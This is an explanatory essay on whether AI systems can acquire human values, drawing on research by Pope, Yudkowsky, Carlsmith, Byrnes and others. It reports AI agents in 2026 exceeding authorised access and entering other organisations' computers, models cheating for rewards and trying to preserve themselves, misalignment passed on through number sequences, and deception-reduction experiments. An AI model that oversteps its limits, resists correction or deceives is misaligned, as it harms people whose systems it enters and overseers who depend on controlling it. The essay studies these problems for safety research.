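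Another experiment is harder to explain by the copying of characters. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a "teacher" model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers had it produce only sequences of numbers, filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. The effect depends on the two models having the same or a very similar starting point, so the numbers probably carry traces of the teacher's network that only a closely related model can pick up. Engineers may thus have to worry about influences on an AI that parents have never had to consider. But no human teacher could make a child cruel by dictating numbers, so the experiment is not a reason to think that human values are equally delicate.

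### Agents that went too far

An AI system's answers to questions are limited evidence of how it will act. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers, had done things nobody had authorised. Some entered other organisations' computers without permission.

Any respect for rules that these systems would have professed in conversation didn't reliably control what they did. They failed to act on it in unfamiliar conditions, where a real value ought to show. But this doesn't mean the agents wanted to harm anybody. A system that developers reward for finishing tasks learns to get around obstacles, and a limit on its access can be one more obstacle. People with ordinary values do this too. A teenager who breaks into a school's computer to see whether it's possible may be a loving brother and a loyal friend. Cases where agents break their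 limits also get far more attention than the many tasks agents complete without trouble, so we can infer little from them about how often agents respect those limits.

In December 2025, Carlsmith said that researchers had seen models cheat for rewards and try to preserve themselves, but had not seen a model reason that its values were alien to ours and that it should therefore take over the world. Exceeding a limit to complete a task is closer to cheating than to that kind of reasoning. It is still worrying evidence that a value such as respect for other people's property is weak in these agents, or gives way easily to the goal of finishing.

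### Good manners and bad arithmetic

Pope's remark about GPT-3's poor multiplication was part of his 2022 argument that people's skill at social behaviour and difficulty with physics are no sign of a brain specialised for ancestral life. He pointed out that language models were already arguably better at social behaviour than many people, while original research in physics was far beyond them. A brain that natural selection had built for hunting and arguing over food would show the same pattern, but natural selection had never shaped the models.

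One critic replied that the models had learned social behaviour only as it appears in text, and would surely behave differently from people in unfamiliar situations. The experiments with insecure code partly support this. Pope's argument has the further problem that the models learned from human writing, so the pattern in them is not independent of the pattern in people. People write a great deal about friendship, betrayal and status, but seldom write out the multiplication of two long numbers. If selection did specialise the human brain for social life, people would write a lot about social life, and a model trained on their writing would look specialised too.

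By 2026 the best language models could solve research-level problems in mathematics, and OpenAI had published new proofs by one of its models. Developers achieved much of this by rewarding models for correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, and by letting them write out long calculations before answering. GPT-3 was therefore weak at arithmetic largely because of what it had practised and because it had to answer at once.

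This supports Pope's general view, because a broadly similar kind of network became good at mathematics when its training changed, as we should expect if data and rewards determine what a general learner becomes. But it weakens his example. He had taken the weakness that models shared with people to suggest a shared cause, which is now much less convincing, since people still find mental arithmetic hard after years of school. Part of the parallel may survive, because Yudkowsky's example was multiplication without pencil and paper, and both people and language models do far better when they can write down the intermediate steps. None of this shows where values come from, because a model can learn to prove theorems without caring about anyone.

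### Building the wince

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people came to feel for others by using their own minds to model them. If that is how concern arises, engineers might be able to build the mechanism instead of waiting for it to appear. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues made an early attempt in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They cite studies in which brain responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlapped more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

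Researchers gave a language model pairs of almost identical prompts. In one, the model intends to steal something and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. They measured the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt and trained the model to make the two patterns more alike.

They tested the result with a story in which the model wants to steal an expensive object. Bob, a burglar, wants it too and asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The "treasure hunt" in the last column is a different story about misleading a rival, and the researchers didn't use it in training.

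| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

In the main story, telling the models to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, the models could still distinguish their own view from Bob's. When Bob had seen an object somewhere else, two of the models always correctly reported where he thought it was, and the third did so 95 per cent of the time.

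These are large effects from a simple method, but they may have little to do with empathy. The model would recommend the expensive object to itself, so a model that merely treated Bob as itself would give the same answer as an honest one. A test could distinguish these possibilities by giving Bob and the model different preferences. If the model preferred a painting and Bob preferred a clock, a model that was concerned for Bob would send him to the clock, while one that confused Bob with itself would send him to the painting. In the main stories, their preferences are always the same. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and they propose harder tests with models that conceal their aims for a long time.

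Their second experiment used no human text. Two tiny neural networks controlled a blue and a red agent in a simulated space with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent could tell the goals apart, and the red agent tended to follow it. When the researchers rewarded the blue agent for trapping the red one at the fake goal, it learned to lead the red agent there first. They then continued training with the same reward plus a penalty for internal differences between "self" and "other". The blue agent came to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

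In this experiment, however, "self" meant that the red agent was out of sight, and "other" meant that it was in view. The penalty therefore pushed the blue agent to respond the same way whether or not it could see the red agent. An agent that ignores its companion will head straight for the real goal, and the companion will benefit by following it. That is safer than leading the companion into a trap, but it looks more like indifference than empathy.

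### Cooperation without human text

Systems that learn without human data avoid the copying problem, and some are extremely capable. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and soon beat the strongest existing programs. It acquired no concern for anyone, but this was not a fair test of whether it could, because these games involve nobody to care about and one player's gain is always the other's loss.

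Games in which several agents have partly conflicting interests are a better test. In the same year, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had two agents collect apples in a simulated field, where each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when they were scarce. In another game, two wolves hunted the same prey, and both earned more if they were close together when one caught it. They learned to hunt together. Larger networks were more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the wolf game, so greater ability made the agents better at whatever each game rewarded, not consistently more or less moral.

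Researchers can also change the rewards. In 2018 Edward Hughes, Leibo and colleagues studied a group of AI agents that could harvest apples only if some members cleaned a polluted river. Agents rewarded only for their own apples mostly left the river dirty, and the apples stopped growing. When the researchers penalized some agents for earning more than the others, the group did much better. This fits the moderate version of the hypothesis, since the agents behaved well after the researchers supplied a social reward. But the penalty depended only on the difference in earnings, so it would also have been zero if every agent had earned nothing.

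Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported a less appealing form of cooperation in 2020. They simulated companies whose pricing programs learned by trial and error and couldn't communicate. The programs learned to cooperate stably by keeping prices above the competitive level, which made customers pay more. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs as punishment and then gradually returned to high prices. This is much the same logic as Tit for Tat, and the programs learned it without human genes or human text.

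As Soares warned, cooperation of this kind can end once the partner has nothing left to offer. A test of concern for others would therefore have to check whether the agent helps someone who can neither reward nor punish it, even when helping sets back its own goals. The pricing programs would fail this test because their customers' losses played no part in what they learned. But they were also far too simple to represent another person's welfare, so we can infer little from their failure about what a much more capable learner would come to care about without human text.

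## What the answer implies for giving AI human values

When parents punish children for stealing, some learn only not to get caught, but most come to feel that stealing is wrong. In a 2022 chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky, published the next year as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander said that nobody is going to rerun evolution to get a moral AI, but asked why researchers couldn't observe how evolution built morality into people and then give an AI the same design.

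Yudkowsky answered that this wouldn't work with anything like current training methods. Natural selection slowly adjusted the small part of the genome that wires the brain, which he guessed to be about 7.5 megabytes. Developers of language models instead use gradient descent, which directly adjusts the connections of an enormous network, a little at a time, to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent wouldn't produce a mind like an evolved human's, whatever developers chose to reward, least of all one that learns "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught stealing".

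Alexander then asked whether a network with the size and structure of a brain and the experiences of a child wouldn't turn out the same as the child, almost by definition. Yudkowsky thought it obviously wouldn't, because a child's experiences aren't in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander decided that he had confused two kinds of learning. In people, evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and follow different rules, while in an AI a single process takes the place of both.

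He may have conceded too much. If the learner, the rewards and the experiences are the same, the values should be too, which is all Pope's screening-off argument claims. Yudkowsky objects that nobody trains AI that way. This is true, but it doesn't show that nobody could, and Yudkowsky said he didn't expect advanced AI to come entirely from current methods.

Alexander also suggested how children could become honest without special inborn machinery. A five-year-old tries out both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", but is too young to judge when that will happen. The child gets caught either way, settles on "never steal", and doesn't reconsider it later. Yudkowsky replied that people obviously do have such machinery, and cited the card puzzles about cheats, which are weaker evidence than he implied. Even if Alexander is right, his explanation isn't very reassuring about AI.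 Developers may keep training a system after it has become good at predicting what they will notice, and by then the rule about not getting caught earns more reward than "never steal".

### What a developer would have to supply

A developer has three ways to build an AI that people can live with. The first is to repeat the process that forms values in people and let the AI arrive at those values itself. The second is to have the AI learn the values from what people say and do. The third is to build an AI that is safe even though it doesn't share human values. How much work each takes depends on where human values come from.

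| Human values depend mainly on | Repeating the process | Learning from what people say and do | Safety without shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | A learning rule that generalises as the brain's does | Examples of human judgement, and tests of how a different learner extends them to new cases | Reliable obedience to limits under the AI's own learning rule |
| Inborn rewards | The brain's social rewards, or a working substitute | Judgements that reveal what those rewards led people to care about, and training that makes the AI care too | Limits that hold in an AI without compassion |
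| Upbringing and culture | Companions, teachers and something like a childhood | Records of many cultures, and a decision about which to follow | Limits, and a decision about who may give instructions |
| All three, sensitively | A close copy of a human brain and a human life | Data on nearly everything people care about, and constant correction | Limits that are much less sensitive to training than values are |

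If human values depend on the brain's learning algorithm, giving an AI that algorithm would be hard, because the developer would have to discover it and give up a method that already works well. Having the AI learn values from people looks easier, but an AI with a different algorithm might agree with people about every example it learned from and still disagree about a new case.

The first route looks best if inborn rewards matter most. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* pointed out that parents have only indirect influence on a child's reward system, because it is inside the child's head, whereas programmers can write an AI's reward function however they want. The evidence from psychopathy suggests that leaving out a social reward might be a mistake, but it doesn't show what reward to write.

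If upbringing and culture matter most, much of what the developer needs already exists in writing. But people in fifteen societies divided money in quite different ways, so somebody would have to choose between cultures or find a way to combine them.

In the last case, repeating the process means making something close to a person. Yudkowsky said that the way to get humans again is to rerun something a lot like Earth, and that he and Alexander would both object morally to doing that to beings who can feel. That makes the third route the most attractive, and its requirements change least from row to row, but it still depends on whether obedience to limits is easier to produce than kindness.

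### Painting and photography

Pope prefers the first route. On AXRP he compared it to reproducing a classical painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a person with a brush can. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turned out to matter, only the repainted picture would have any of it. Pope thinks human values are like this. Developers can usually train a system to do whatever they can measure, so the danger is in what nobody knew they had to measure. Repeating the process that produced human values gives the best chance of getting those things roughly right.

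Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, replied that a good camera is much easier to get than the ability to paint. He also described aiming instead for a method that would pull an AI towards whatever people want. The people would still be there with all their wishes, so the developer would be less likely to forget a wish. Pope doubted that such a method exists. He thought the goals a system ends up with needn't match its training target, and gave the example of GPT-4, whose goal, in his view, isn't to predict text with as little error as possible.

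This reply is also a problem for Pope, because if training doesn't reliably produce the goal a developer chose, a developer who tries to repeat a human childhood can't be sure of the result either. Filan's point that people are still there is only partly right, since people can't report a wish they have never noticed having.

One of Pope's examples shows how much people leave unsaid. Someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out. Values affect which plans come to mind as well as how people rank them. A developer who collected only rankings might never learn this, because nobody would think to list the explosion.

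But people do write about firefighters, so a language model picks up some of the unnoticed part of human values, perhaps a good deal of it, without anybody measuring it. A developer who builds an artificial childhood for an AI can leave something out as easily as one who writes a list of human wishes, and we don't know which omissions would matter.

Pope thinks developers are already close to the human process, since brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with some learning from reward. He was pleased by the paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which mixed human preferences into the whole of pretraining. He noted that a child's rewards also operate from the start. Training this way makes a model's learning more like a child's, but if human values depend mainly on what the brain rewards, it leaves out the most important part.

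### Writing the rewards

Byrnes wants to find that part. He thinks some future AI may learn much as the brain does, with a steering part that programmers write by hand, as the genome wires the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of such systems, distinguishes "controlled" AI, whose designers have a specific aim in mind, from "social-instinct" AI, whose designers build in drives like the ones behind human sociability. He argues that a loving human family would not be enough for an AI, because somebody would still have to write the drives that respond to the experiences a family provides.

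Byrnes's research programme follows from this. In the concluding chapter he proposes to work out exactly which fairly simple functions the steering part computes, and how these lead, after a lifetime of learning, to people's moral thoughts and behaviour. *Reward Function Design* calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof that some rewards produce agents that aren't ruthless. But *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) says that the brain's rewards lead to compassion and respect for norms "at least, sometimes", and that his hypotheses about how they do so need much more data on the brain's wiring.

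Some inborn responses would be easy to program. The human brainstem seems to detect faces mainly from three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle, and engineers already have far better detectors. They could also program responses that humans don't have, such as finding cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. But no detector responds to another person's welfare, and Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that finding code that would produce good social motives is still an unsolved problem.

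Even correct rewards may not be enough to give an AI human values. *The alignment problem*, an earlier chapter, explains that many different motives can fit the same history of rewards. If the programmer catches every lie, penalizing lying is the same as penalizing getting caught. An AI could also come to want the reward itself. If a person presses a button whenever the AI behaves well, the AI might torture the person until they press it.

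The programme still seems well worth pursuing because it is the only one of these proposals that would directly test whether a few social rewards are enough. A designer who understood the drives might also be able to leave out those behind envy and revenge. But the existence proof shows only that human rewards can produce people who are decent while living among others about as strong as themselves. We have much less evidence about how decent people would be with nobody to stop them, and the evidence we have, from the history of absolute rulers, is not encouraging.

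### A million copies

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a developer can rely on the process or on a copy of its results, and they give a further reason on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. People's values differ a great deal, although their brains are nearly the same. If natural selection had been an engineer trying to make a species that reliably pursued one outcome, this variety would be a bad sign, because engineering depends on getting the same result every time.

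How bad a sign it is depends on the result the engineer wants. Yudkowsky and Soares say "alignment is hard" means that it is hard to get a superintelligence that doesn't kill literally everyone. They also believe that a large majority of people would choose for life on Earth to continue. By that standard, the process that gives humans their values nearly always succeeds, and disagreements about politics and religion don't count as failures.

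Rare failures to develop concern for others would matter more in AI than in humans. Suppose a process produces a mind without this concern one time in a hundred. Among a million people, about 10,000 would lack it, and the rest could usually restrain them. If a developer runs the process once and copies the result a million times, there is a 99 per cent chance that all the copies care about others and a 1 per cent chance that none do. The expected number without concern is the same, but if the process fails, none of the copies would care enough to restrain the others.

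Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers would solve the problem if they had many decades and unlimited attempts. They are pessimistic largely because they believe a failed attempt with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

### An AI that refuses

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith finds alien motives in AI plausible. He also grants that a mind that pursued slightly wrong long-term aims with unlimited power would leave a world almost worthless to us. But he denies that developers need to build what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI that people could safely allow to run the universe without correction. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, which is closer to what Yudkowsky calls "corrigible".

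Such an AI needs to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself out of its owners' control, but it doesn't need to want the same future as people do. Carlsmith compares it to an honest person who won't tell a lie even to prevent themselves from telling five lies later. That person isn't trying to minimize the total number of lies, so there is no target for a powerful mind to pursue to a strange extreme. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty would refuse to say slightly different things, which is often fine.

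In his December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith compared AIs with alien motives to image classifiers. Adding the right pattern of static to a picture of a gorilla can make a classifier call it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. Yet classifiers label ordinary new pictures well enough to be useful. An AI with alien motives may likewise behave oddly in some situations, but it would cause disaster only if it behaved badly in a situation that actually arises, and in a way that gives it power.

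A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that nobody is searching for the worst picture on the program's behalf. But a clever AI with a goal does search through its options, so it would come across the strange ones. If it has a long-term aim and a list of forbidden actions, it may find a harmful action that isn't on the list. Carlsmith agreed that this is a real difficulty. He would prefer that AI systems have no long-term aims except those they need to follow instructions safely.

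Carlsmith and Byrnes differ about how much small errors in an AI's motives would matter. Carlsmith says that people have argued at length that values are fragile, but that nobody has given a comparable argument about corrigibility. In *The alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that an AI that wanted to do what a person wants would let that person shut it down, but he warns that if designers get this motive slightly wrong, the AI may well start pursuing dangerous subgoals. The 2026 cases of agents getting around their limits suggest that training doesn't yet reliably produce the necessary refusals, although they don't show how hard it would be to do better.

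If Carlsmith is right, the weird quirks hypothesis matters much less for safety than either camp first supposed. It still matters somewhat, because people find it harder to predict a mind unlike their own. He says it seems extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds more intelligent than humans to turn down chances to gain power. He hopes to use less advanced systems to find a better arrangement.

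Human values might even make an AI less safe. Ordinary people don't let others shut them down or rewrite their beliefs. An AI with a human-like character might react the same way, though Carlsmith notes that it would be in a position no human has ever been in. Few of us would trust a human with absolute power, even one with ordinary values. But a completely obedient AI is only as good as whoever gives the orders. Carlsmith therefore suggests that it might be better to have an AI that refuses to take part in something terrible but doesn't resist when its owners retrain it.

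### Local teams and irregular verbs

Even if kindness arises in almost any social learner, an AI that learned among others would not necessarily be kind to us, because learners can share a tendency but direct it at different groups. For example, football fans in most countries support the local team, and this nearly universal habit leads people in one city to support Liverpool while people in another, about thirty miles away, can't stand it.

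Caring about others may follow a rule of the same form, such as "care about those you grew up with and depend on". Rats raised by another strain helped strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. If every social learner followed such a rule, AI systems that spent their training working with thousands of others, and depended on them to succeed, would come to care mainly about one another, as one of Pope's readers feared. So even if kindness were proven universal, the developer would still have to arrange whom the AI depends on, or teach it a concern that doesn't depend on acquaintance.

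Whether human values are an accident doesn't settle whether a machine can learn them, though people tend to assume it does. English has the past tenses "went", "brought" and "took" because of historical accidents, and another planet would surely never produce them. Language models still use them correctly because people write them all the time. If something has an accidental origin, a machine is unlikely to invent it but may still learn it from examples.

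Something simple and universal can be impossible to learn from the wrong examples. "Don't steal" is a simple rule, and perhaps every society has it. But if a learner sees only thefts that somebody caught and punished, the examples fit "don't get caught stealing" equally well, and more of them won't help. Let q be the chance that an example distinguishes the two rules. The chance that none of n independent examples does so is

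(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each example has a one in a thousand chance of showing the difference, 1,000 examples leave a 37 per cent chance that the learner has never seen it, and 5,000 leave less than 1 per cent. If no example can show the difference, the learner will never see it, however many examples it gets. The content of the examples is therefore what matters. The origin of values has some indirect effect, because values with many accidental details take more examples to learn, and people seldom mention a value that everyone around them shares.

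An AI could also learn what people value without adopting those values. *The alignment problem* quotes Alexander's thought experiment in which aliens tell us that they created us but made a mistake, because we were supposed to eat our children. They offer to insert the missing gene. Even if they proved all this, we would fight them despite understanding their intention perfectly.

### An AI that learns where its values came from

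An AI that adopted human values would presumably read about evolution at some point. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask whether that should change its mind about those values. They begin with somebody who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. On evolutionary debunking arguments, the same is true of values, because they were shaped by natural selection, which favoured reproduction and not moral truth, so we have no good reason to trust them.

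Philosophers disagree about whether such arguments work. The weird quirks hypothesis makes little difference to the arguments, because selection might give every species in the galaxy the same value even if that value were incorrect. Some philosophers hold that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, which would make the origin of those attitudes less worrying, though Dale and Saad think the arguments still partly apply to this view.

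An AI might find such an argument convincing even if it is bad. Dale and Saad think hiding the arguments from an AI would be risky, since a capable system would probably find or reinvent them and might conclude that people had hidden them because they were sound. Training an AI to accept them all could quickly destroy the values its developers wanted. Training it to accept only the good ones could also go wrong. An AI that learned to give up prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling might go on to give up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad favour giving several moral views a say in what the AI does, as in a parliament, so that one clever argument can't decide everything.
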